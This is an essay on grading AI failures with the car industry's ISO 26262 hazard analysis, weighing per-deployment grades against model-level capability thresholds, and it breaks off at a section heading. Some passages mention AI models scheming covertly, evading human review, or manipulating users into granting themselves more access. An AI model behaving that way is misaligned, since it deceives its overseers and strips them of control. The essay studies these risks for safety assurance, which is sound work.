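# Grading AI failures by where the AI is used, with hazard-analysis methods from the car industry

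## How carmakers grade a hazard

Carmakers use hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) to decide how much care a vehicle's electronics need. Engineers list the ways a function could go wrong on the road, judge how badly each could hurt someone, and give each a grade. The grade is called an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) and runs from A, the lowest, to D. The procedure comes from ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles.

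Carmakers assign an ASIL to a fault in a particular situation, so the method might also suit grading the failures of AI systems. The same large language model may write party invitations in one product, where an invented detail is a nuisance, and summarise medication lists in another, where it could kill someone. One view is that each deployment should have its own grade, a deployment being the model together with its task, users, tools, permissions and human checks. Another is that the grade should attach to the model itself, and a third is that the car ratings do not fit AI at all. All three views depend on details of how the car grades work.

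The scheme descends from IEC 61508, a general functional safety standard that ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, adapted for road vehicles. ISO published the first edition of ISO 26262 in 2011, for passenger cars. The second edition, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), came out in December 2018 and extended the requirements to trucks, buses and motorcycles. ISO has since marked it for revision. The grade determines how much work a developer must do. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) describes the ASIL as a degree of rigour, with a higher ASIL requiring more demanding testing techniques and fuller documentation. A higher ASIL can also mean extra hardware, such as redundant components or an external monitor, according to *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications* (Becker, Nasser and Brewer, 2020), a study for the US Federal Transit Administration.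 Events too mild or too unlikely to need an ASIL are graded QM, for quality management, and a company's ordinary engineering practice is enough for them.

Harm here means injury to people, so a wrecked car with nobody hurt does not count. The hazards include only those caused by malfunctions, meaning departures from what the designers intended. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as built but not well enough, a topic called safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF).

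### From a function to a hazardous event

Analysts begin by defining the item, which is the function under study. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) describes this definition as an outside view that covers what the function does at the level of the whole vehicle, where its limits lie and what it interacts with. The hardware and software that carry out the function come later, and must include at least one sensor, one controller and one actuator.

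Then they assume that the item malfunctions and use a short list of guide words to think of the ways it might. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (Abbaspour, Arab and Mousavi, 2024) lists "no", "unintended", "early", "late", "more", "less", "inverted" and "intermittent". For braking, these words suggest a car that does not brake, brakes without a command, brakes late or brakes too hard. The analysts drop combinations that make no sense, such as "more" for a signal that can only be on or off.

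Analysts do not count the item's own safety mechanisms at this stage. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (Schranner, Abassi Misheni and Warnecke, 2020) draws this rule from the 2018 edition. A backup circuit inside a headlamp unit, for example, cannot lower the unit's grade, because engineers use the grade to decide whether the unit needs a backup circuit. Becker and colleagues note that analysts may credit measures outside the item when they judge how easily people can avoid the harm, provided that no single failure would disable both the item and the outside measure.

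A hazard is what a malfunction makes the vehicle do, such as speed up when it should not or drift out of its lane. Analysts cannot grade a hazard on its own, because unwanted acceleration, for example, is more dangerous at a junction full of pedestrians than on an empty straight road. They therefore pair each hazard with operational situations, the circumstances in which the fault could occur. They call each combination of a hazard and an operational situation a hazardous event, and grade that.

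Becker and colleagues studied nine kinds of driver assistance for a 40-foot city bus and identified 18 hazards. Two have no counterpart in a car: the bus moves while the passenger door is open, and the bus stops too far from the kerb for people to get off safely. The team then built operational situations from 13 categories, including speed, traffic, road shape, weather, lighting and whether the passengers were sitting or standing.

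### The three ratings

Each hazardous event receives a rating for severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C). The percentages below are guide values rather than definitions.

| Class | Severity: how badly people could be hurt | Exposure: how often the situation arises | Controllability: how likely people are to avoid the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | S0: no injuries | E0: incredible | C0: controllable in general |
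| 1 | S1: light and moderate injuries | E1: very low probability | C1: simply controllable; at least 99% of drivers avoid harm |
| 2 | S2: severe and life-threatening injuries, survival probable | E2: low probability; below 1% of operating time | C2: normally controllable; 90 to 99% avoid harm |
| 3 | S3: life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or fatal ones | E3: medium probability; 1 to 10% of operating time | C3: difficult or impossible to control; fewer than 90% avoid harm |
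| 4 | (no such class) | E4: high probability; above 10% of operating time | (no such class) |

Analysts can grade severity with the Abbreviated Injury Scale, a medical ranking of single injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (untreatable). An event reaches S1 when the chance of an injury at level 1 or above exceeds 10%. The same threshold applies to injuries at level 3 or above for S2, and level 5 or above for S3. Analysts consider everyone at risk, including pedestrians and people in other cars.

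Exposure depends on where and when people drive. The German car industry association's catalogue, which Schranner and colleagues use, lists driving straight ahead on a road with normal grip as E4 and driving on a slippery road as E3. Exposure is therefore the same for every technical variant of an item that serves the same purpose, but severity and controllability may change with the design. A heavier or faster variant can do more damage and leave less time to react.

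Exposure also depends on place. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* gives the example of black ice on a bridge, which a driver in Manitoba will meet far more often than one in Florida. The article labels the band below 1% as E1 and the band from 1 to 10% as E2, each one class lower than in the table above. Those labels cannot be right, because the scale rises by factors of ten and ends at E4. If E2 reached 10%, E3 would cover everything from 10 to 100%, and nothing would be left for E4.

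Controllability usually concerns an average driver who is fit to drive and has ordinary training, but the definition covers everyone involved. Kugler Maag, a consultancy, gives the example of a pedestrian who might jump out of the way. Analysts must also allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as following the car in front too closely. But the controllability classes assume an attentive driver, according to *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026), and a driver who has not noticed the fault cannot correct it.

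Much of this is judgement, and under the 2018 edition, analysts pick the higher class where there is reasonable doubt. But a higher ASIL makes development noticeably more expensive, and Schranner and colleagues repeat an earlier warning that manufacturers therefore lean towards lower ones.

### Reading off the ASIL

With the ratings settled, the grade comes from a table.

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
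|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

Schildbach's shortcut for the table is to add the S, E and C ratings. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and anything lower means QM. The shortcut works only when none of the ratings is zero. For example, a fatal hazard in an everyday situation that people can generally control (S3, E4, C0) also adds up to 7, but it is rated QM. Of the 36 combinations in the table, 18 are rated QM and only one is rated ASIL D.

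Why should adding work, when risk is normally a matter of multiplying? The answer lies in the spacing of the classes. Neighbouring classes of exposure and of controllability differ by an order of magnitude, and Electronic Design infers from the standard's own examples that this means a factor of ten. Once the fault is there, the chance that it hurts someone is roughly

P(harm, given the fault) ≈ P(being in the situation) × P(nobody avoids the harm).

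If each class stands for a power of ten, the class numbers behave like logarithms, so adding E to C is equivalent to multiplying the two probabilities. Severity classes aren't based on such a ratio. Including S in the sum is a convention, and it matters because it treats one class of severity as equivalent to a factor of ten in probability. For example, a probably fatal event in a situation that takes up 5% of driving time ranks the same as a severe but survivable one in a situation that takes up 50%.

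The table also lets analysts lower a grade artificially by splitting a situation into narrower ones. Suppose drivers spend 5% of their time on unlit roads at night, which is E3. If an analyst splits that situation into ten by weather, traffic and the sharpness of the bends, each may account for about 0.5%. Each is then E2, and every grade drops a level, though drivers spend as much time on unlit roads as before. Becker and colleagues repeat the standard's warning that a situation must be detailed enough for analysts to rate, but broad enough that the detail does not lower the ASIL improperly.

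For each hazardous event that has an ASIL, the analysts write a safety goal, a top-level requirement specifying what must not happen. The goal takes the ASIL of its event. If several events lead to similar goals, the analysts may merge them and give the merged goal the highest ASIL among them. Each detailed requirement inherits the highest ASIL of the goals it serves, and so does the hardware or software that fulfils it. The one permitted way to lower the ASIL is to use two sufficiently independent elements that could each satisfy the requirement alone. The engineers may then develop them to lower ASILs than a single element would need.

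### A worked example: both headlights go out

The following ratings are illustrative. A real analysis would have to defend each of them with data or expert judgement.

The item is a car's headlight function, including the switch, control unit and lamps. The guide word "no" gives a malfunction in which both headlights go out while the car is moving. Three operational situations are enough to show the method.

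| Operational situation | S | E | C | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving in daylight | S0 | not needed | not needed | none | QM |
| Driving at night on a lit street | S2 | E4 | C1 | 7 | ASIL A |
| Driving at night on an unlit road | S3 | E3 | C2 | 8 | ASIL B |

If the headlights fail by day, the driver can still see and nobody gets hurt, so the hazard is rated S0 (no injuries) and needs no further rating. On a lit street, the car is harder for others to spot and might hit a cyclist at town speed. The injuries could be severe, but the street lamps let nearly every driver see enough to slow down and stop. On an unlit road, the driver loses sight of the next bend at perhaps 90 kilometres an hour. Most drivers will brake in a straight line and avoid a crash, but a few in every hundred will crash, and they may die.

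The unlit road is graded B and the lit street A only because people are more likely to die on the unlit road. By the guide values, the two events fall in the same probability band. On the lit street, the situation could take up as much as 100% of operating time, and at most 1% of drivers fail to avoid the harm, so the product is at most 1%. On the unlit road, the situation takes up at most 10% of operating time, and at most 10% of drivers fail to avoid the harm, so the product is again at most 1%.

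A single safety goal can cover both events at night: the car must not lose both headlights while driving in the dark. The goal takes ASIL B, the higher of the two grades, and the daylight event adds nothing to it. The grade is sensitive to the analysts' assumptions. If they decided that fewer than 90% of drivers would cope on the unlit road, C2 would become C3 and the goal would rise to ASIL C. The goal would also rise to ASIL C for a car sold mainly in a region with long winters and few street lamps, where cars spend more than a tenth of their driving time on dark roads.

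### Where the failure rate comes in

Analysts assume the fault will happen and then work out how much assurance against it people need. The ratings in the example would therefore be the same whether the headlights went dark once in a thousand hours or once in a hundred million.

Exposure is the term readers most easily misunderstand, because it sounds like a failure rate. Kugler Maag warns that it estimates how likely a driver is to be in a situation where an error could matter, not how likely the error is. The same mistake appears in the research literature. Abbaspour and colleagues define exposure as the frequency or likelihood of the hazard occurring while the vehicle operates, which, taken literally, would include the failure rate.

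Some engineers think the grade should also account for the failure rate. In *Development and Validation of Functional Model of a Cruise Control System* (2016), a design team found that some of its hazardous events reached ASIL C, mostly because cars spend so much time on highways and city streets. The team objected that the malfunctions themselves would be very rare, and that the high grade would add cost, complexity and development time for little reason. The team is right that speed limits and corners seldom let a car reach high speed on a city street, so an analyst should give "high speed on a city street" a lower exposure rating than "city street". The rest of the objection is circular. Malfunctions in a finished car are rare because engineers worked to make them rare, and the ASIL determined how much work they had to do. If engineers could use the expected rarity to justify a lower grade,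 that grade would require less work, and the malfunctions might then be more common than expected.

Failure rates enter later, as targets. Schildbach lists how often random hardware faults may violate a safety goal: 10 times per billion hours of operation for ASIL D, the highest grade, and 100 times per billion hours for ASIL C and ASIL B. He gives no comparable figure for software. He argues that software does not wear out or fail at random; its errors come from mistaken specifications and coding bugs, and testing alone cannot find them all. A higher ASIL for software therefore means a stricter development process.

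### The same hazard in different hands

A hazardous event combines a hazard with a situation, so the same hazard can get different grades in different situations. Becker and colleagues grade "excessive vehicle propulsion", when a bus accelerates more than it should, as ASIL C in adaptive cruise control, where the bus could well strike a pedestrian or cyclist at over 30 miles an hour. In automated parking they grade it ASIL A, because the bus moves slowly in a yard, so the injuries would be lighter and the operator has more time to step in. Of the nine systems, five that run while the bus is in service got grades between A and C, three that work mainly in yards and parking areas got A, and object detection got QM.

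The grade also depends on who is driving. City buses meet more pedestrians and cyclists than cars do and carry standing passengers, which raised the ratings for severity and exposure. But the team estimated that 90 to 99% of trained bus drivers could avoid a given harm (C2) where fewer than 90% of ordinary motorists might (C3), so the grades ended up close to those for cars. Steering was the main exception, because a bus fills most of its lane and even a skilled driver has very little time to react if it veers towards a cycle lane.

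The team found exposure harder to grade. The average vehicle rarely crosses railway tracks, but a bus with tracks on its route crosses them on every run. The team found no guidance in the 2018 edition on how to rate a situation that is rare in general but routine for a particular vehicle. Because its study was not about a specific route, the team used national averages and cautioned that a manufacturer analysing its own system might reach different grades.

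## The case for grading each deployment separately

Becker and colleagues gave the same unwanted acceleration a grade of C in a bus's cruise control and A in its parking system. By the same reasoning, an AI model can't be given a hazard grade until someone specifies what it is for, who uses it and what checks surround it.

The three ratings are hard to assign without considering a specific deployment. Rating severity requires a person the error could hurt, rating exposure requires a situation in which that could happen, and rating controllability requires someone who might prevent the harm. A model on its own comes with none of these, so an analyst would have to imagine a use for it and rate that use instead.

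Lohn (2020) followed similar logic in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, which compared image classifiers with the existing safety levels of several industries. These included the Safety Integrity Levels of IEC 61508, the general standard from which the car grades derive. For systems that people use only occasionally, that standard sets targets per use, from one failure in ten uses at the lowest level to one in ten thousand at the highest. The best classifiers of 2020 got more than one image in a hundred wrong, which Lohn placed at the lowest level. For systems that run all the time, the targets are per hour, and the classifiers did far worse against them. A classifier looking at ten images a second would have needed an accuracy of 99.999997% to reach even aviation's lowest hourly target, one failure in a thousand hours. So even the accuracy a model needs depends on how people use it.

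The error rates are six years old, but Lohn's other point does not depend on them. Safety levels apply to a system or a function, and a component need not meet them by itself. Without changing the AI component, engineers can improve controllability by giving a human the chance to step in, or lower exposure by keeping a self-driving car to sunny, dry places. Conversely, Lohn expects some car systems to move to higher ASILs as automation leaves drivers less able to help.

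Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reach a similar position out of concern that people might lose control of advanced AI systems. They focus on the deployment context (the use case and the environment around it), affordances (the resources through which the system can affect the world) and permissions (what it has authority to do with those resources), because operators can already restrict the deployment. They set aside the system's capabilities and tendencies because researchers do not yet understand well enough how these contribute to a loss of control. They do not claim that a model has no grade of its own, and they do not use the car ratings.

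### One wrong dose, four deployments

Suppose a language model that summarises hospital letters occasionally writes a dose ten times too high, such as 50 milligrams instead of 5. As in the headlights example, the ratings below are illustrative, and the analyst assumes that the error happens.

| Deployment | S | E | C | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students practise on invented letters in a classroom | S0 | not needed | not needed | none | QM |
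| A pharmacist compares every summary with the letter | S3 | E4 | C1 | 8 | ASIL B |
| The patient reads only the summary | S3 | E4 | C3 | 10 | ASIL D |
| The patient reads only the summary, at a clinic where risky drugs appear in under 1% of letters | S3 | E2 | C3 | 8 | ASIL B |

The classroom has no patients, so nobody can take the overdose. If the students were nurses who then used those doses on a ward, that would be a different deployment, and an analyst would have to reassess the risk.

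In the other three rows, the operational situation is a letter listing a drug that could kill at ten times the dose, such as morphine, so the severity is S3. At a large hospital, such drugs might well appear in more than a tenth of the letters, which makes the exposure E4.

The rating for the pharmacist is C1, on the assumption that pharmacists catch at least 99% of tenfold errors before the patient takes anything. A patient who has only the summary has nothing to compare it with. Some patients will think ten tablets odd and ring the hospital, but an analyst could not assume that nine in ten patients would, so the rating for the patient is C3.

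The same model makes the mistake equally often in every row, yet the results range from QM to ASIL D. The pharmacist and the small clinic each lower the result from D to B because, by the guide values, each limits the harm to at most 1% of the errors. If the clinic also hired a pharmacist, the sum would fall to 6 and the result to QM, though the error could still kill someone.

The calculation for the clinic assumes that the summariser is no more likely to get the dose wrong for a risky drug than for any other. That may be false for drugs that rarely appear in its data. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, warns that machine learning can overemphasise common data and overlook conditions that are extreme but critical. If the summariser is least accurate on rare, dangerous drugs, B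 is too low a grade for the clinic.

The B grade for the deployment with a pharmacist is just as open to challenge, because it depends on how many errors pharmacists catch. If they caught 95%, the controllability rating would change from C1 to C2 and the grade would be C. If they caught fewer than 90%, the grade would be D, the same as with no pharmacist.

A hospital also cannot credit every human check. Becker and colleagues describe a condition for buses that would apply here too, that no single failure may disable both the item and the outside measure. Suppose the hospital scans paper letters, and one program turns each scan into text for both the model and the pharmacist's screen. If that program reads 5 as 50, the summary and the letter on the screen both show 50, and the pharmacist finds that they agree. The hospital can also count the pharmacist only once. If the pharmacist has already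 brought the grade down to B, the summariser itself has to meet the requirements for a B, and the hospital cannot count the pharmacist's corrections towards them.

These grades help hospital managers see what a decision would require. If they want to drop the pharmacist's check, they would need a summariser developed to the strictest level, and they can ask the supplier whether it has one.

### Counting exposure in letters

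Carmakers rate exposure as a share of operating time. That measure works poorly for a summariser, which may finish a letter in seconds and then sit idle for an hour. The example instead counts the share of uses, an adaptation for AI that is not in the car standard. The per-use targets in IEC 61508 are a partial precedent, though they apply to failures rather than exposure.

A share does not depend on volume. Suppose the summariser gets a dose wrong in one letter in 10,000, and a fifth of the letters list a risky drug. A national service that handles a million letters a month will send out about 20 dangerous summaries a month. A practice that handles a hundred letters a month can expect about one every forty years. Both are E4, and if the patients read only the summaries, both are graded D. The same is true of the car classes, because selling more cars does not change the share of time that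 each one spends on unlit roads. Estimating how many people a service will hurt requires a separate calculation.

Averages can hide the worst cases. A supplier with two hundred clinics might find that risky drugs appear in 0.8% of all letters, and rate the whole service E2. If one of those clinics treats cancer, a third of its letters might list such a drug. Becker and colleagues found the same problem with buses that cross railway tracks on every run. Grading by deployment would give the cancer clinic its own rating, but it multiplies the work, and somebody has to notice that the clinic is different.

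The car standard's warning against defining situations in too much detail matters more here, because a list of drugs makes it easy to split one situation into dozens. If twenty risky drugs each appear in 0.9% of a hospital's letters, grading them separately makes each one E2 and gives a B. Together they could appear in 18% of letters, which would give a D.

### Checks that the operator does not control

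The hospital employs its pharmacist and can insist on the check. Other operators have less say over what happens around their AI. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) sort deployments of AI agents by how much governance the agents share. An agent here is a language model that plans, acts and observes the result in a loop. An insurer may govern every agent in its own claims-processing pipeline. In a marketplace, its agents follow rules shared with other firms, and on the open internet no central authority governs the agents. Reid and colleagues conclude that the deployment determines which controls are available and who can apply them.

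They do not use the car ratings, but the consequence for controllability is fairly clear. The insurer can put a human check at each step of its own pipeline but not inside a stranger's agent. If a bad payment instruction travels through several outside agents before anyone sees it, an analyst would have to give the same insurer's agent a worse controllability (C) rating on the open internet than in the insurer's own pipeline.

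Deployments also change after grading. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to push AI into higher-stakes uses with wider permissions. They also warn that a future, highly advanced system might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more access. Cars cannot do this. A grade based on a list of permissions is out of date once the list grows, so grading this way requires someone to monitor the deployment for as long as it runs.

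### Usage levels for AI in safety systems

Standards bodies have begun to classify AI by its use, but only where it involves safety functions. A safety function, such as an emergency shutdown, brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there. The 2024 ISO/IEC report covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that engineers use to design safety functions. It classifies AI by usage level, which depends on the AI's final impact on the system, and by technology class, which depends on how far existing functional safety standards apply to the technology.

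Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) describe six usage levels, from A1 to D, in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*. At A1, the AI works within the safety system and makes decisions automatically. At D, the AI is not part of the safety function and cannot affect it, because engineers have separated the two. The letters run the opposite way from the car grades, so usage level D is the mildest and ASIL D the most demanding. The AI technology has its own classes, and engineers can develop and review class I with existing techniques, class II only partly and class III not at all.

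Flehmig and colleagues apply the scheme to a station that pumps compressed hydrogen from the shore into a ship. If hydrogen leaks, one AI model estimates how fast, and another forecasts how the gas will spread, so that operators can act before there is enough of it to burn. A conventional controller, independent of the AI, shuts everything down if the gas reaches that concentration. A bad forecast cannot stop the shutdown, so Flehmig and colleagues place the AI at level D. If engineers rewired the station so that the forecast alone triggered the shutdown, the same two models would be making automatic decisions inside the safety system and would belong at A1.

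This supports grading by deployment, but a usage level covers much less than a hazard grade. It describes how much influence the AI has over safety, not how badly people could be hurt or how often the dangerous situation arises. An AI that forecasts hydrogen leaks and one that forecasts drips from a garden hose could both be level D. The hydrogen station's independent shutdown suggests a remedy for the patient who reads only the summary and has no such backup. Pharmacy software with fixed maximum doses, kept separate from the language model, could block the release of 50 milligrams whatever dose the summary gave.

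The 2024 report is guidance rather than a standard. When it came out, the mature functional safety standards did not cover AI, and some of them forbade its use. A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is being developed in three parts. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry at the German standards institute, Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards such as IEC 61508, so it will not replace them. The proposal for Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, describes guidance on the same subjects. Part 3 gives examples, and the voting and comment period on its committee draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026. In October 2026, Flehmig and colleagues described the successor as still under development.

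### NVIDIA's preliminary score

The chip company NVIDIA grades its AI products partly by use. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes the version of the procedure that applies from August 2025. A preliminary assessment gives each product a model risk (MR) score from 1 to 5 on three criteria, and the highest of the three becomes the overall score.

| Score | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy |
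|---|---|---|---|
| MR1 | Retail, entertainment, no intended industry | Object detection, clustering, recommendations, machine translation | Model that answers requests through an interface |
| MR2 | Manufacturing, financial services, education, agriculture | Image or speech synthesis, visual reasoning, text generation | Deterministic agent |
| MR3 | Healthcare, robotics, transport, politics | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Non-deterministic agent |
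| MR4 | Defence and security | Biometric identification, a wide variety of distinct capabilities | Autonomous agent with human oversight |
| MR5 | (no entry) | A wide variety of undefined capabilities | Autonomous agent without user approval |

Simkin and colleagues illustrate the scheme with an object detector. Using one to monitor stock levels in a shop, under human supervision, is relatively low risk. Using the same type of detector to look for surgical instruments is riskier, because a mistake there directly affects a patient's safety. In the table, the shop detector scores 1 and the surgical one scores 3, entirely because they are used differently.

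The score determines what documentation and approval a product needs, much as an ASIL determines the engineering work. At MR1 and MR2, engineers document their evaluation results. At MR3 they also document what they did to reduce the risk, with periodic reviews. An MR4 product needs a detailed assessment, which scores individual hazards from 1 to 64, and approval from the head of the business unit. At MR5, an independent committee must give the approval. If NVIDIA moved a product from transport to defence, its score would rise from MR3 to MR4, and the head of the business unit would have to approve it before release.

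As in the car standard, ordinary safety measures do not lower the initial score. A perception module for a self-driving vehicle stays at MR3 even if it is perfectly accurate and has backups.

The car method adds three ratings, so a low exposure can offset a high severity. NVIDIA's method takes the highest score, so low scores on other measures can't reduce the result. A detector at a shop door that acts without anyone's approval would score 5 for autonomy and therefore 5 overall, two levels above the detector that only watches surgical instruments. Simkin and colleagues concede that such a simple method has problems with reliability, but they consider it a better guide to risk than the amount of computation behind a model.

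The effect is largest for general-purpose models. In the four dose deployments, a model that can only generate text, and only in response to requests, scores 2 in the classroom, because education is MR2, and 3 in each of the medical deployments, because healthcare is MR3. A model with a wide variety of undefined capabilities has a capability score of 5, the maximum. Because the highest score determines the result, this model gets 5 whether it is used in the classroom, with the pharmacist or with the patient alone.

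NVIDIA allows a model's score to drop to 4 only if the company tests the model within a well-defined operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which a product should work, and then restricts it by technical means to those conditions. For the summariser, the restriction might be software that accepts only hospital letters and returns only a summary in a fixed form. Even then, the summariser would score 4 in both the classroom and the ward.

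So NVIDIA grades a narrow product by its use, but a broad model keeps its high score whatever its use. The "no intended industry" entry shows why the company needs the second rule. A model with no stated use gets the lowest possible score for use, and would look harmless if its undefined capabilities did not raise the total to 5. Grading strictly by deployment would mean leaving such a model ungraded until a customer chose a use for it.

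That customer may be the only one able to do the grading. NVIDIA supplies many of its models as files for others to build on. When it assesses a model without a specific use case, it applies its controls to the model and the training data, and records any assumptions about intended use in a model card, a document for customers. A sound deployment grade requires knowledge of both the model and the ward, but the supplier does not know the ward and the hospital probably did not build the model.

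### A deployment that nobody has described

Sometimes even the developer does not specify how an AI will be used. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

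DeepMind published no analysis of how much rigour such a case requires, so the reviewers made their own from severity, exposure and controllability, using the car industry's grades as a model. Severity was easy to rate, because sabotage of code or research, disruption of Google's services and help with biological weapons would all fall in the highest class of any recognised scale.

DeepMind's safety case applies to "internal deployment", without details of which teams will use the model, for what, or under what oversight. The exposure therefore depends on how that phrase is read. If the phrase covers all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees, the model might work on Search, Android and Chrome, which serve billions of people. If it covers only DeepMind, the model works inside an organisation whose AI research has effects around the world. Barrett and colleagues call the exposure substantial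 on either reading.

Barrett and colleagues also could not assume good controllability, since a scheming model would by definition be hard to detect. DeepMind had not described its human oversight in enough detail, and people who review AI work can suffer from alert fatigue or trust the machine too much. They concluded that the deployment was highly critical and that a comparable profile in a car or an aircraft would trigger the strictest requirements. They did not assign severity, exposure or controllability classes, or an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL).

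They also use "exposure" more loosely than carmakers do. A figure of billions of users measures reach, whereas the car rating would measure the share of the model's work that takes place where sabotage could do severe harm. An assistant that drafts emails for all 185,000 employees has enormous reach, but perhaps few of its tasks touch anything dangerous. One that edits security software all day for a team of ten has very high exposure despite its small reach. With severity and controllability both at 3, moving from E2 to E4 raises the rating from ASIL B to ASIL D, so the missing description could change the rating by two levels.

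Under the car method, the grade would stay the same even if DeepMind objected that its tests found the model incapable of scheming. That evidence would count towards the assurance instead.

The reviewers say, however, that settling what "internal deployment" means would not have changed their conclusion. This weakens the case for grading each deployment separately. If every likely use of a model would be graded near the top of the scale, a developer gains little by grading the uses one at a time. It may prefer to set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which it promises stronger safeguards.

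## The case for grading the model itself

Barrett and colleagues judged DeepMind's internal deployment highly critical without knowing which teams would use the model or for what. People who would grade the model itself think graders usually lack this information about general-purpose models, which are built for no single task. They argue that nobody can list all of such a model's uses in advance and that its danger depends mostly on the worst of them, so the developer should grade it by what it can do, before anyone deploys it.

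The simplest reason to grade the model itself is the number of possible uses. Becker and colleagues needed 13 categories of operational situation to analyse nine functions of one kind of bus. A language model's uses are not limited in this way. Ten kinds of task, ten groups of users, ten sets of tools and five arrangements for human checking would give 5,000 deployments before an analyst had listed any hazards. The analyst could group similar deployments, but a group can hide its worst one, as the supplier's average hid the cancer clinic.

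Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with enough computing power can then run it. The developer can't see who is using the model, take it back, or insist that a pharmacist checks the output. Users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. An analyst would have to assume the worst plausible deployment, so the grade would in practice be a grade for the model.

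Hostile misuse is a deeper problem because it invalidates the arithmetic behind the car grades. A headlight fault doesn't make a driver more likely to be on an unlit road, so analysts can multiply the chance of being in that situation by the chance that nobody avoids the harm. But someone who wants to attack a power company with an AI model chooses the target, supplies the tools and keeps away anyone who might interfere, which makes both the situation and the harm more likely. Car analysts do allow for foreseeable misuse, such as following too closely, but that misuse is careless rather than hostile.

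Suppose one request in a million to a popular chatbot comes from such a person. This exposure is E1 when counted as a share of uses, so even a fatal attack that nobody could stop (S3, E1, C3) gets ASIL A, the lowest grade. But if the chatbot handles a billion requests a month, a thousand of them are attempts at an attack. Capability thresholds avoid this problem because they are based on what an attacker could do with the model, however rare attackers are.

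Finally, a deployment may change after the analyst grades it. A hospital might add a button that sends the doses in a summary straight to the pharmacy, or leave the pharmacist's post empty after a resignation. Either change could turn a B into a D, even though the model is the same. A grade that didn't rely on the pharmacist would still be valid.

### How capability thresholds work

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists capability thresholds among the elements that twelve developers' safety policies share. A developer works out how a model could contribute to a disaster, picks an ability that the disaster would depend on, and tests each new model for it. If a model has the ability or comes close, the developer must apply the safeguards it promised for that threshold.

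OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, revised the scheme, it explained that a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. High capability requires safeguards before deployment, and Critical capability requires them during development as well.

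GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at Critical, for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, this means that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI began the safeguards before it was sure that Astra had reached the Critical level. It announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), only that it could not rule that level out. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, such as isolated testing and limited access to networks and tools. Car analysts similarly pick the higher class when there is reasonable doubt.

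Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets four thresholds in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. A model reaches one of them if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them. For models that reach this threshold, Anthropic promises filters that are hard to get around, exemptions from the filters for trusted users, and continual attempts to break its own defences.

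Another Anthropic threshold, for automated research, has unusually definite numbers. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, with two years' progress in one, and automation is a plausible cause. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold (3 × 3), and a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

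Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, uses thresholds called Critical Capability Levels to identify when a model could pose severe risks without extra safeguards. In 2025 the company added a level for harmful manipulation. According to AI News, a model reaches this level when it is powerful enough to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes contexts. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies safeguards before a model reaches a level, which leaves some room for error in the tests.

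A model can be at the top level for one ability and far below it for another. This partly answers the complaint that grading a model by its worst use burdens its other uses. A filter against weapons questions should rarely affect a student summarising invented hospital letters, even though the model has the same safeguards for everyone.

But the thresholds cover only a small part of what a hazard analysis does. Most developers concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A model crosses a threshold by being good at something dangerous, so the summariser that writes 50 milligrams instead of 5 could make that mistake every day without coming near any of the thresholds described here. Car analysts deal almost entirely with failures like this, where a system does an ordinary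 task badly.

### What the developers have committed to
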